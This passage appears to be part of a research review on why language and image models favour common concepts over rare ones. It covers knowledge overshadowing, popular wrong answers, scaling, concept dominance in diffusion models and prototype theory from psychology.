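These results come from one model and one type of sentence. The parser found a usable subject, verb and object in only about 10% of captions, and 36 of the 100 extractions that the researchers checked by hand should not have been made. In a later web version of *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, Lovering says that reinforcement learning has apparently helped newer image models with such prompts, but he expects the underlying problem to persist in a milder form.

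### Knowledge overshadowing in language models

Stronger evidence of competition comes from text, where researchers can write the training data themselves. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, studied questions that contain several conditions. They define overshadowing as the case in which a model answers almost as if one of the conditions were absent:

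p(y | A, B) ≈ p(y | A)

Here y is the answer, A is the dominant condition, and B is the condition that has little effect. In one example, a request for a female researcher in deep learning yields Yoshua Bengio, a man, which fits "deep learning" (A) but not "female" (B).

The researchers fine-tuned language models on invented facts so they could control how often each answer occurred. A typical item described an event and included a question about where it happened. Most events in a set had the same answer, such as Dubai, and a few had a different one, such as Istanbul. Other tasks had questions about when an event happened, a person's gender, or who was not a member of some group.

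The researchers then asked about the rare cases and measured how often the model gave the common answer. They divided this rate by the rate at which the model correctly recalled the common cases to get a relative error rate. If a model recalls 90% of the common cases and gives the common answer to 45% of the rare ones, its relative error rate is 50%. Unlike ordinary accuracy, this measure counts only the errors in which the model gives the common answer.

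For Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta with seven billion parameters, the relative error rate rose with the imbalance in every task:

| Task | 10 common to 1 rare | 25 to 1 | 50 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of an event | 46% | 50% | 59% | 71% |
| Place of an event | 51% | 59% | 68% | 74% |
| Gender of a person | 58% | 60% | 63% | 68% |
| Negated question | 73% | 77% | 82% | 83% |

In the follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, expressed the pattern as three formulas:

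R = α log(P / P₀)

R = β log(L / L₀)

R = γ log(S / S₀)

R is the relative error rate. P is relative popularity, the number of common examples divided by the number of rare ones. L is relative length, the total number of tokens in the shared wording and the distinguishing words, divided by the number in the distinguishing words. S is the number of parameters in the model. The Greek letters and the quantities marked with a zero are constants fitted to the data. Each formula describes how R changes when one of P, L and S varies and the other two stay fixed.

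The results for places in the table above fit the popularity formula well. The rate rises by 23 points from 10:1 to 100:1. If it rose linearly with the logarithm of the ratio, it would be about 60% at 25:1 and 67% at 50:1, and the measured rates were 59% and 68%. The fit is less close for Pythia-410M, a much smaller model, where more than half of the increase on the same task came between 50:1 and 100:1.

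Relative length matters because a single distinguishing word can have little effect in a long prompt. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the word "singer" is one token and the shared wording is six, so L is 7. The model answered with Kim Jong Un, a politician. Zhang and colleagues also give an example from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When asked a short question about a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box, GPT-4o gave a 0% chance of finding it alive. When the word "dead" appeared in a longer description of the experiment, it answered 50%, as in the famous version with a living cat.

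The researchers established the formulas by training models on sequences of random tokens, which ruled out interference from earlier knowledge. They then used the fitted formulas to predict error rates for models fine-tuned on the invented facts, and the predictions were off by an average of 8% of the actual rate.

They explain the pattern as over-generalisation. From many common examples the model learns a rule, such as "events like these happened in Dubai", and applies it to the exception too. As theoretical support, they derive an upper bound on the model's error for the common pattern, which includes the term

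√(log(1/δ) / 2m)

where m is the number of common examples and δ is the probability that the bound fails. A tenfold increase in m makes this term about three times smaller, so the guarantee for the common pattern improves. However, a bound on errors for common cases does not by itself imply more errors on rare ones. The link between the two rests on the experiments.

### Subtracting the common answer

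If the common answer wins because the model neglects a word, comparing its predictions with and without that word should reveal the problem. Zhang and colleagues turned this into a remedy called CoDA, which requires no further training. It masks one token of the prompt at a time and checks whether the predictions change. When masking a word makes little difference, CoDA treats that word as overshadowed. It then scores each plausible next token y by

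log p(y | full prompt) − log p(y | prompt with the word masked)

and chooses the highest score.

Suppose someone asks a model for a famous African researcher in machine learning. The model gives Bengio, who is Canadian, a probability of 40% and a less famous Nigerian researcher 4%. With "African" masked, the probabilities are 50% and 0.5%. Including the word therefore multiplies Bengio's probability by 0.8 and the Nigerian researcher's by eight, so CoDA chooses the Nigerian researcher. To avoid promoting nonsense, CoDA considers only tokens with at least 1% of the top token's probability. Classifier-free guidance uses a similar difference between predictions in image generation, but it removes the whole prompt instead of a single word.

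CoDA raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B's chat version from 29% to 42% on a test in which the model must end a familiar proverb with an unfamiliar word. It raised accuracy from 9% to 27% on questions about passages in which researchers had replaced a well-known fact. Most answers were still wrong in both tests, but the gains show that the model could already have produced some of the correct answers and had given more familiar ones instead. An earlier version of the method, in the 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues, reduced error rates by 11% to 39% of their original values. Repeating the neglected condition in the prompt was unreliable and increased the error rate in several tests.

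### From invented facts to ordinary training

Using invented facts lets researchers vary the number of common examples while leaving the rare ones alone. For each task, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built ten sets of statements at each of six common-to-rare ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. With exactly one rare statement in every set, this comes to 1,980 statements, the number they list. The rare statement therefore appears equally often at every ratio, while the number of common statements increases.

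Some of the increase in errors could still come from guessing. A model that has forgotten the rare statement may guess according to how common each answer is, and would then pick the common answer more often at 100:1 than at 10:1. This effect should be small, because the common answer's share rises only from 91% to 99%. For places, the error rate at 10:1 was 51%. If the model recalled the rare statement equally well at both ratios and otherwise guessed in this way, the error rate at 100:1 would be about 56%, but it was 74%. If the number of rare statements also stayed fixed in the 2024 experiments, the additional common statements made the rare one harder to recall.

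These experiments are good evidence that competition can happen, but the size of the effect in ordinary training is much less certain. The models went through the same small datasets 40 times, whereas pretraining usually covers most of its text once or a few times. The answers were also arbitrary. One example says that the toy company Majorette moved its headquarters from Paris to London and gives the location of this event as Istanbul, while similar events in the set happened in Dubai. Nothing in the description suggests Istanbul, so the model has to memorise an exception to a simple rule. An okapi, by contrast, has a long neck and a brown coat in every photograph, which a network can use to distinguish it from a zebra. A rare fact on the web may also appear in several wordings, alongside related facts that support it.

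The 8% prediction error shows that the pattern is regular across datasets built in the same way, but the same constants may not apply to web text. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot measure the popularity of knowledge precisely in large, noisy datasets.

The researchers also examined one model trained on ordinary text, OLMo, whose training data are public. When they asked it for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included men, but they counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones, so the rare concept may have been missing from what the model learned. When they asked for outstanding black scientists, the model listed people whom the researchers identified as white or Asian, although they counted 15,204 mentions of the requested combination against 120,650 of the alternative. This example is more informative because a concept with 15,000 mentions is hardly rare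 in absolute terms. It supports the researchers' view that even fairly common knowledge can be crowded out by something more common. However, they present only five such prompts, which they chose to illustrate the problem.

### How popular the wrong answers are

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, looked for the same pattern in six language models, none of them trained on a deliberately unbalanced dataset. They asked the models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They couldn't inspect the models' training data, so they measured the popularity of a person or city by how many language editions of Wikipedia had a page about them. When ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) was wrong, its answer was more popular than the correct one in about 40% to 70% of cases, depending on the type of question. For the five open models, the range was 44% to 79%.

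If wrong answers were as popular as correct ones on average, they would still be the more popular of the two about half the time, so a figure of 44% or 50% is not evidence that popular names attract errors. The evidence is clear for basketball players' birthplaces, where the wrong answer was more popular in 69% to 79% of the open models' errors. ChatGPT's wrong answers in that category appeared in a median of 186 Wikipedia editions, compared with 75 for the correct cities. For films, the wrong directors were less popular, with a median of 5 editions compared with 21 for the correct ones. ChatGPT answered 94% of the film questions correctly, so its few errors may have concerned unusually obscure films.

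Ni and colleagues also checked whether wrong answers were closely connected to the question, such as a film's producer given in place of its director. They counted the Wikipedia articles that mentioned both the answer and the subject of the question. Only 5% to 10% of the open models' wrong answers about films shared more articles with the film than the correct director did. So the wrong answer was usually not a close associate of the film, and it looks more like a guess by a model that hasn't learned the answer. The equivalent in the okapi example would be drawing a popular animal that has little to do with okapis.

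The birthplace results fit that interpretation too. The open models answered at most 13% of those questions correctly, and popular cities dominated their errors. A big city is a sensible guess when a model doesn't know the birthplace, because more players come from big cities. A model can therefore favour popular answers even if it never learned the correct fact well enough for that fact to compete. Ni and colleagues describe their findings as correlational, and the study doesn't separate guessing from crowding out.

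The models were often confident in their popular mistakes. Across models and question types, they assigned their wrong answers an average probability of 0.77. A separate program that combined this probability with measures of popularity lowered the average confidence in wrong answers to 0.25. Much of that reduction came from ordinary recalibration, which lowered the average to about 0.31 without using popularity. Popularity information was more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

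### Whether larger models do worse

According to the third overshadowing formula, larger models make more errors of this kind. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress information more efficiently, so they merge a rare case into the common pattern more readily. If this applied generally, larger models would make crowding out worse.

The evidence that larger models make more errors was already mixed in the 2024 experiments. On the artificial sequences, the Pythia models' average error rate was about 77% at 160 million parameters, 78% at 1.4 billion and 82% at 2.8 billion. But at the most extreme imbalance, 100:1, the smallest Pythia model made more errors than the largest (96% compared with 93%). Models with six or seven billion parameters averaged about 90%, but they came from other families and also differed in architecture and training data.

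Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, give reasons to expect the opposite. In their account, a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. Retrieving a concept i produces

rᵢ = ⟨vᵢ, vᵢ⟩ + Σⱼ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩, for j ≠ i

where the vectors v represent concepts. The first term is the signal from the requested concept, and the sum is interference from the others. Two random directions in N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. Training on more examples of a concept strengthens its signal, while a larger network reduces the interference. An okapi and a zebra probably overlap more than two random concepts, so this average may understate interference between similar ones, but extra dimensions still leave more room to separate them.

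Smith and colleagues tested 38 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, by asking each for ten academic references on each of 24 topics. An automated service checked whether the references existed and whether their details were correct, and a language model judged their relevance. For the 16 models in the main analysis, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the combined score followed

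quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S + constant)

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of academic works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Both coefficients are positive, so larger models did better, and all models did better on topics with more literature. In this formula, ten times as many parameters raise the score as much as about 1,600 times as many works on the topic. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in scores.

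Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The correct references from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The smallest models produced some of the most obvious cases of dominance. Eight of the nine political science references from a one-billion-parameter model were the same famous book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. An eight-billion-parameter model gave at least one first author the surname "Smith" in each of the 24 topics.

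This agrees with an older result, cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), that accuracy on rare facts rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size within one family of models. But a larger model could make fewer errors overall while a greater share of them were popular substitutes. When Ni and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 models to name film directors, the wrong director was more popular than the correct one in 56% of errors at 7 billion parameters, 48% at 14 billion and 55% at 32 billion. This limited check shows no clear trend.

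Larger models do seem to be worse at preserving unusual details when they compress text. *When Less is More* (2026) examined systems in which one language model compresses a text into a few lists of numbers and another reconstructs it. Larger compressors were more likely to replace unusual details with familiar ones, turning a white strawberry into a red one and a blue-banded bee into a honey bee. The researchers also changed facts in the source text and asked questions about them. After 16-fold compression, 82% of answers were correct with a 3-billion-parameter Llama compressor, compared with 65% with a 90-billion-parameter one.

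Compression, unlike ordinary prompting, limits capacity. Some of the source's details may be lost, and a model with more knowledge of the world has more to fill the gaps with. Even under compression, the smallest compressor was not always the best. At 64-fold compression, the Llama models with 1 and 90 billion parameters both scored 53%, while the one with 3 billion scored 62%.

Earlier research on *inverse scaling*, in which larger models do worse on a task, went through a similar revision. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) recounts that tests in 2023 found larger models worse at some tasks that pitted instructions against strong prior knowledge, but many of the declines reversed when researchers tested still larger models. The paper's own comparison of vision-language models found a smaller model clearly ahead in 375 of 10,434 comparisons on particular types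 of question. Those questions weren't specifically about rare concepts, but the result shows that larger models occasionally do worse.

Making models larger has not removed the disadvantage of rare concepts. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size that Smith and colleagues tested, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million academic works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which had 32. The researchers estimate from their formula that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarer topic. They note that showing that frequency has a causal effect would require pretraining models of the same capacity on data in which a concept's frequency varies. Measuring competition would also require varying the frequency of the concepts most similar to it while keeping its own frequency fixed.

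## Why visually uniform concepts dominate an image

A zebra can displace an okapi because the two animals look alike and photographs of zebras are far more common. The prompt "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster" usually produces the castle without the coaster, and resemblance cannot explain this because castles and drinks coasters look nothing alike. Jeong and Lee saw the coaster go missing in both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL.

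Jeong and Lee attribute this to the similarity of the castle's photographs. In LAION, nearly all of them show the same white facade and pointed towers in an Alpine setting, while coasters vary in shape, pattern, colour and material. They hypothesize that a model learns a rigid representation of something that always looks the same and a more flexible one of something that varies, and that the rigid one dominates when a prompt combines them. Kamath and colleagues suggested that a consistent appearance makes a word easier to learn. If Jeong and Lee are right, it also makes the concept harder to combine with others. They did not compare how often castles and coasters occur in the training data, so frequency could also contribute to this example.

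### A score for dominance

To measure dominance, Jeong and Lee had a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, answer N yes-or-no questions about each of the two concepts in every generated image. One question was whether a coaster was visible, and another was whether a structure was clearly identifiable as the castle. If C₁ is the number of "yes" answers for the dominant concept and C₂ the number for the other one, then

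dominance score = C₁ × (N − C₂) / N² × 100

The researchers set N to 5. If the judge answers "yes" to all five questions about the castle and to one about the coaster, the score is 5 × 4 / 25 × 100 = 80. An image scores 0 if it clearly shows both concepts, because N − C₂ is 0, or if it shows neither, because C₁ is 0. A high score therefore requires one concept to be present and the other to be missing or hard to recognise, which distinguishes dominance from general failure.

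Jeong and Lee treated scores above 36 as dominance. An image scores 36 if, for example, the judge, Qwen2.5-VL, gives three "yes" answers for one concept and two for the other. They chose this threshold because three quarters of the images from 300 comparison prompts, for which Stable Diffusion usually draws both concepts, scored 36 or less. To check the judge, they had 17 people label 300 images. The majority label agreed with the judge for 85% of the images from dominance prompts and 90% of those from comparison prompts.

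### How the benchmark selects its prompts

Jeong and Lee built their benchmark, DominanceBench, by searching LAION for short captions that combined an artist, a landmark or a fictional character with an everyday object such as a mug, a rug or a tote bag. They generated ten images for each caption with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and kept the caption only if at least seven images scored above 36, which left 300 prompts.

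The researchers chose these prompts because Stable Diffusion 1.4 does badly on them. This selection also raises the rates for other models, since prompts that are hard for one model are often hard for related models. To estimate how much, they assembled 300 more prompts from the same names and objects without testing them first. The table gives the share of prompts whose average score reached the threshold.

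| Model | DominanceBench | Unfiltered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 93% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 70% | 51% |
| SDXL | 85% | not reported |
| PixArt | 67% | not reported |

Filtering added 19 percentage points to the rate for Stable Diffusion 2.1, so the rates for SDXL and PixArt would probably also be lower on unfiltered prompts. Even the unfiltered rates don't apply to two-concept prompts in general, because every prompt pairs a famous name with a product or similar object. Some captions read like shop listings, such as "The Colosseum Rome Italy Carry-all Pouch". A few of the apparent failures may be ambiguous, because a square coaster with a castle printed to its edges, photographed from above, could look much like an ordinary picture of the castle.

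The benchmark by itself is weak evidence that uniformity causes dominance. Jeong and Lee measured how much the LAION images for each kind of concept differed, using distances between their CLIP representations. The median distance was 0.31 for landmarks, 0.44 for characters, 0.466 for artists and 0.467 for objects. By this measure, images associated with artists are hardly more uniform than images of objects such as mugs and coasters. CLIP distances may understate how uniform an artist's style is when the paintings have different subjects, but these measurements don't establish that.

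### Changing how much the photographs vary

Jeong and Lee got stronger evidence by controlling the uniformity themselves. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 to learn new concepts named with "sks", a string that had no useful meaning for the models before fine-tuning. They trained separate models to learn "sks castle" from photographs of Neuschwanstein, "sks mountain" from Machu Picchu and "sks arena" from the Colosseum.

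For each concept, the researchers built five sets of 120 photographs, grouped by CLIP similarity. The similarity threshold was 0.95 for the most uniform set and fell in steps of 0.05 to 0.75 for the most varied. The researchers confirmed the overall trend in variety with a second image model, DINOv2. They trained each Stable Diffusion model for 100 passes through one set and kept its text encoder fixed.

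The researchers then asked for each new concept together with an ordinary one, using prompts such as "A sks castle with a fountain nearby" and "A fountain next to a sks castle". Each model received 100 prompts, half in each order, and generated ten images per prompt.

Dominance generally increased as the training photographs became more uniform. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the mountain's dominance score was about 30 points higher with the most uniform set than with the most varied one. In version 2.1, the difference was about 7 points. The trend was statistically significant in five of the six combinations of concept and model. The exception was the arena in version 2.1, where scores barely varied. Similar experiments with the Minions, who are cartoon characters, and with Van Gogh's style gave the same pattern. The pattern also held when a different judge, InternVL2.5, scored the castle, mountain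 and arena images.

This design supports a causal claim because it holds the other main possible causes constant. Every castle model was trained on 120 photographs, 100 times each, so concept frequency did not differ between models. The models also used the same name for the concept and had the same prior training on ordinary castles. That prior training caused little dominance by itself, since at most 18% of the prompts exceeded the threshold before fine-tuning. The text encoder was also identical, so the differences must have arisen in the network that generates the image.

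The effect of the more varied photographs is less clear. They might make it easier for the model to include a fountain, which would raise C₂, or they might make its castles less recognisable, which would lower C₁. If C₂ stays at 1, a fall in C₁ from 5 to 3 lowers the score from 80 to 48 without making the fountain any more visible. Jeong and Lee describe the images from the varied sets as more balanced, but they report only the combined score. The captions probably varied more too, because a program wrote one for each training photograph.

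Uniformity can be seen as a kind of frequency. If all 120 photographs show nearly the same view of a castle, 100 passes give the model 12,000 examples of that view. If they are divided equally among twelve views, the model gets 1,000 examples of each. The castle is equally frequent in both sets, but the single view in the uniform set appears twelve times as often as each view in the varied one. The same mechanism might help explain why generated clocks show 10:10, but this experiment did not vary one attribute on its own, such as the position of the hands.

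The size of the effect in ordinary pretraining is uncertain. A model can easily overfit when it trains on the same 120 similar photographs 100 times, whereas pretraining includes many other concepts and usually repeats each picture far fewer times.

### Attention in the first steps

Jeong and Lee also examined cross-attention between the prompt and the image. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 remove noise with a U-Net, a network that reduces the image representation to a coarse grid and then enlarges it again. It has 16 cross-attention layers, and layers 5 to 10 work at low resolution. For each layer, the researchers averaged the attention that every token received across the image and calculated

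focus = (a_max − a_others) / (H / log₂ N)

Here a_max is the highest weight given to any token and a_others is the average weight of the rest. N now stands for the number of tokens, and H is the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly attention is spread. The score is high when one token receives much more attention than the others. (The full formula adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.)

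At the first of the 50 denoising steps, attention in the low-resolution layers was more concentrated for DominanceBench prompts than for comparison prompts. In layers 8 to 10, the token with the most attention belonged to the dominant concept in 253 of 300 prompts (84%) in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 162 of 300 (54%) in version 2.1. The result for version 2.1 depends heavily on which layers are measured. It was 72% in layer 10 alone and 26% in layers 5 and 6 together.

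Attention to the other concept often fades soon afterwards. For the prompt about the Colosseum pouch, "pouch" initially received strong attention in the U-Net's middle layer. Over the next ten steps, the regions where it was the most-attended word shrank rapidly, and the final image contained no pouch. On average across the benchmark, attention to the dominated word fell from the earliest steps, while attention to the dominant word rose or stayed about the same. However, the researchers tracked each word in the layers where it received the most attention, and these layers differed, so the two trends are not directly comparable.

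An early peak in attention predicts failure poorly on its own. With the best settings Jeong and Lee found for Stable Diffusion 1.4, a warning based on the focus score flagged 65% of the DominanceBench prompts but also 25% of the comparison prompts. For version 2.1, the figures were 67% and 35%.

Changing the attention weights reduced dominance only slightly. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average dominance score fell from 80.1 to 77.3 when the researchers increased attention to the dominated word during the early steps, to 78.7 when they reduced attention to the dominant word, and to 74.8 when they did both. Early attention therefore seems to contribute to dominance.

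### Disabling attention heads

Each cross-attention layer contains several heads, which calculate separate sets of attention weights in parallel. Jeong and Lee tested whether a few of these heads caused dominance. They disabled each head in turn by multiplying its scores by 0.00001 before converting them to weights, which makes the head attend almost equally to every token. They counted a prompt as relieved if disabling any single head solved the problem.

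For comparison, they did the same with 500 prompts for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces memorised training images.

| Prompts | Model | Relieved by disabling one head |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised images | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 388 of 500 (77.6%) |
| Dominance | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 136 of 300 (45.3%) |
| Dominance | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 36 of 300 (12.0%) |

Disabling two or three heads at once relieved more cases of memorisation. In cases of dominance, it mostly damaged the images in version 1.4 and left them unchanged in version 2.1. Jeong and Lee conclude that dominance depends on many heads working together, whereas memorisation depends on a few. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because memorisation counted as relieved only if the image no longer resembled a training picture, while dominance counted as relieved only if the score was below 36.

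Researchers dispute whether memorisation is localised. In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) removed the weights that earlier methods had linked to memorised images, then recovered many of the images by adjusting the numerical representation of the prompt. After they removed the weights identified by one of those methods, they could still reproduce 99% of the images. Disabling an attention head may likewise stop one prompt from producing an image without removing what the model has learned. The low rates for dominance still make it unlikely that a simple repair to one or two heads would work.

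### Word order, collisions and starting noise

Models also omit concepts for reasons unrelated to uniform photographs, such as word order. In *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*, Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 400 prompts that each named two animals. The model showed only the first animal in 46% of the images and only the second in 20%. When the researchers reversed the order, 47% of the images showed only the animal that now came first.

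Chen and colleagues trace this to the CLIP text encoder, which processes words from left to right. In "a cat and a dog", the representation of "dog" can include information about "cat", but not the other way round. When they replaced the second animal's representation with one taken from a prompt that named it alone, the ratio of images showing only the first animal to images showing only the second fell from 2.3 to 1.45. But the share of images showing the two animals requested also fell, from 12% to 7%.

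The earlier *Multi-Concept T2I-Zero* (Tunanyan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also traced dominance to the text encoder. Swapping the representations of "cat" and "dog" before encoding changed which animal dominated, but swapping them afterwards did not. The dominant word's representation was often a longer vector. The researchers showed this with example images rather than a large test.

Word order may increase the rates in DominanceBench, since the famous name comes first in captions such as "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster". It can't explain the fine-tuning results, because Jeong and Lee used both word orders and kept the text encoder fixed. Left-to-right processing also can't explain dominance in PixArt, because each word's representation in its T5 encoder depends on the whole prompt.

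*Steer Away From Mode Collisions* (Dutta, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on modes, which are regions of images to which a model assigns high probability. Some training pictures captioned with both a cat and a dog may show a large cat and a barely visible dog. The model may then give high probability to nearly dogless images for the prompt "a cat and a dog", because they overlap with those likely for "a cat". The researchers call this overlap a mode collision and suspect that it occurs partly because training data contain relatively few examples of several concepts together.

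Their remedy favours images that are probable for the whole prompt C but improbable for its individual concepts cᵢ:

p̃(x | C) ∝ p(x | C) / ∏ᵢ p(x | cᵢ)

Suppose a picture dominated by a cat has a probability of 0.02 for the whole prompt, 0.04 for "a cat" and 0.001 for "a dog". A balanced picture has probabilities of 0.01, 0.002 and 0.002 for the same three prompts. The cat picture is twice as probable under the whole prompt, but its corrected score is 0.02 / (0.04 × 0.001) = 500, compared with 2,500 for the balanced picture. The correction favours the balanced picture by five to one.

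The method combines the model's noise predictions for the full prompt and for each concept during the first fifth of the denoising steps. It pushes hardest against whichever concept the current prediction most resembles. With SDXL, the average rating from 11 people, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.53 to 0.88 for prompts with two animals. Ratings rose less for prompts about unusual relations, from 0.50 to 0.62, and fell slightly for complex rare prompts, from 0.63 to 0.61. An automatic measure also improved with PixArt-Σ, a later version of PixArt.

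Dutta and colleagues take these gains as support for their hypothesis, but the gains don't identify the original cause, because pushing images away from a lone cat could help no matter what made the lone cat probable. Their account is also compatible with visual uniformity. If nearly all pictures of a castle look the same, the model may assign that appearance a very high probability, which would make a collision more likely. Neither study tested this connection.

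The random starting noise also affects whether every requested object appears. *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that all four requested objects appeared in only 27% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 31% from version 2. Its method predicts during generation whether an object will be missing and, if so, restarts with another seed. This is useful when success depends mainly on the starting noise, but less useful for DominanceBench prompts, because most seeds fail on them in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

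### Evidence from newer models

FLUX.1 uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, and its text tokens also receive information from the image. Baek and colleagues used this to study omission by training simple classifiers on the internal representations of object words to predict whether the objects would be missing from the final image. The classifiers did little better than chance early in the network, but the best one in the middle layers was 91% accurate. The words' representations therefore carry information about whether the objects have appeared.

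The researchers then shifted those representations further in the direction associated with a missing object. FLUX.1's success rate rose from 81% to 92% on prompts with two objects and from 18% to 40% on prompts with six. Shifting them in the opposite direction reduced the six-object rate to 2%. Shifting them in a random direction raised it from 18% to 30%, so part of the improvement came from the disturbance itself.

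In a more specific test on 100 failed images, shifting the representation of a missing object's word restored that object in 70 cases, while shifting those of words for objects already present restored it in 14. The model could therefore draw many of the objects it had omitted. In a separate test, intervening in only the first five of 30 steps raised two-object success from 82% to 88%, which fits Jeong and Lee's finding that early steps matter. These experiments varied the number of objects, not the uniformity of their training images, so they don't show whether uniform concepts dominate in FLUX.1.

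More recent models also associate certain words with fixed pictures. The prompt "The Dark Side of the Moon" typically produces the prism and rainbow from Pink Floyd's album cover instead of a lunar scene. In *The Persistence of Cultural Memory*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025) tested 767 titles of artworks, albums, films and similar works. When a work had a single standard image, as paintings and album covers do, 40% of images from FLUX.1 Schnell and 62% from Google's Imagen 4 contained a recognisable version of it.

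One study examined what predicts recognition in Stable Diffusion 2.1, using LAION-400M as an approximation of the model's training data. The number of related training images had only a modest positive correlation with recognition. For works with a single standard image, the distinctiveness of the title's wording was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.50. "The Kiss" appears often in LAION, but the model almost never produced Klimt's painting from that title, plausibly because many unrelated pictures have similar captions and the words don't consistently accompany one image. The study is correlational, and older works were also recognised more often, perhaps because people have reproduced them so often.

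## What prototype theory says about typical and atypical members

The members of most categories look quite different from one another. Birds, for example, include robins, chickens and penguins, but people asked to name a bird tend to think of a robin or a sparrow long before a penguin. In the 1970s, psychologists studied why some members come to mind first and found that how often people encounter them only partly explains this.

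### Definitions and best examples

On the classical view, which goes back to Aristotle, a category is defined by a set of conditions that every member meets in full and nothing else does. An even number, for example, is a whole number divisible by two. Anything that meets the conditions is a full member, so 106 is as much an even number as 4.

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted that all the things an everyday word describes share a common feature. He found no feature common to all games, for example. Chess has a winner and a loser, but a child throwing a ball at a wall can't win or lose. He found only similarities linking some games to others, which he compared to the resemblances within a family.

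In 1975, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch had about 200 American students rate, on a 7-point scale, how good an example of furniture each of some 60 items was. Chair and sofa ranked highest, lamp ranked 31st and telephone 60th. These ratings measure *typicality*, which is how good an example of its category people judge a member to be, not how much they like it. Participants in a similar study were told that someone may prefer to own a Pekinese and still consider a retriever a better example of a dog.

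Typicality also predicts what people do. They confirm that a robin is a bird faster than that a penguin is one. When they list members of a category, typical ones usually come first and appear on more people's lists. (Researchers have since compared such lists with language models' answers.) Hearing the word "bird" also helps people identify a picture of a robin more quickly, but doesn't help with atypical birds. A definition that all birds meet equally gives no reason to expect these differences.

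Rosch proposed that people compare members of a category with a *prototype*, a summary or central case. On this account, the edges of a category can be vague because resemblance to a prototype comes in degrees. McCloskey and Glucksberg tested this in *Natural categories* (1978) by asking 30 students, in two sessions, whether each of 540 items belonged to a category. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about items such as bookends, and many changed their answers between sessions.

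### Calculating family resemblance

To explain what determines a category's prototype, Rosch and Mervis (1975) proposed in *Family Resemblances* that the most typical members are those that share the most attributes with other members. They chose 20 members from each of six categories, including fruit, vehicles and furniture. Four hundred students each listed the attributes of six items, one from each category, spending 90 seconds on each. Two judges then removed obviously false attributes and added ones that the students had listed for one item but overlooked for another.

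The family resemblance score of an item i is

F(i) = Σₐ n(a)

where the sum runs over the item's attributes and n(a) is the number of category members that have attribute a. Birds were not among the six categories, but invented counts for a set of 20 birds show how the calculation works:

| Attribute | Birds with it, out of 20 | Robin | Chicken | Penguin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has feathers | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
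| Lays eggs | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Flies well | 16 | 16 | – | – |
| Nests in trees | 12 | 12 | – | – |
| Sings | 8 | 8 | – | – |
| Eats grain | 9 | – | 9 | – |
| People eat it | 5 | – | 5 | – |
| Lives on farms | 4 | – | 4 | – |
| Swims | 5 | – | – | 5 |
| Eats fish | 4 | – | – | 4 |
| Lives on ice | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| **Score** | | **76** | **58** | **50** |

Each bird has five attributes, so the robin scores highest only because more of the other birds share its attributes. Rosch and Mervis also calculated a score by adding the natural logarithms of the counts, in case the difference between one bird and two matters more than the difference between 18 and 19. In this example, the logarithmic scores are 13.3, 11.2 and 9.0, so the order stays the same.

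The scores closely matched the typicality ratings, with rank correlations ranging from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons across the six categories. The logarithmic version gave almost the same results. Four categories had only one attribute that applied to all 20 members, and the other two had none. Some of these universal attributes, such as "you eat it" for fruit, also applied to many things outside the category.

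People who heard about the experiment often insisted that the members of a category must have many things in common, even when they couldn't name any. Rosch and Mervis attributed this belief to people thinking of typical members. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared two. For fruit, the numbers were 16 and zero. Someone who thinks only of oranges, apples, bananas, peaches and pears will find many attributes that fruits share, but will overlook atypical fruits such as olives.

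Typical members also tend to belong less strongly to other categories. A chicken, for example, is an atypical bird, and it is also a farm animal and a food. When students named three categories for each item, the intended category's lead over the others increased with typicality (correlations of 0.67 to 0.83).

In everyday categories, researchers can only observe that family resemblance and typicality go together. Rosch and Mervis therefore invented categories of letter strings, so they could control which strings shared letters. People found strings with more family resemblance easier to learn, recognised them faster and rated them as more typical. These results support the claim that overlap itself produces typicality, at least in simple categories.

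### Common birds that are not typical

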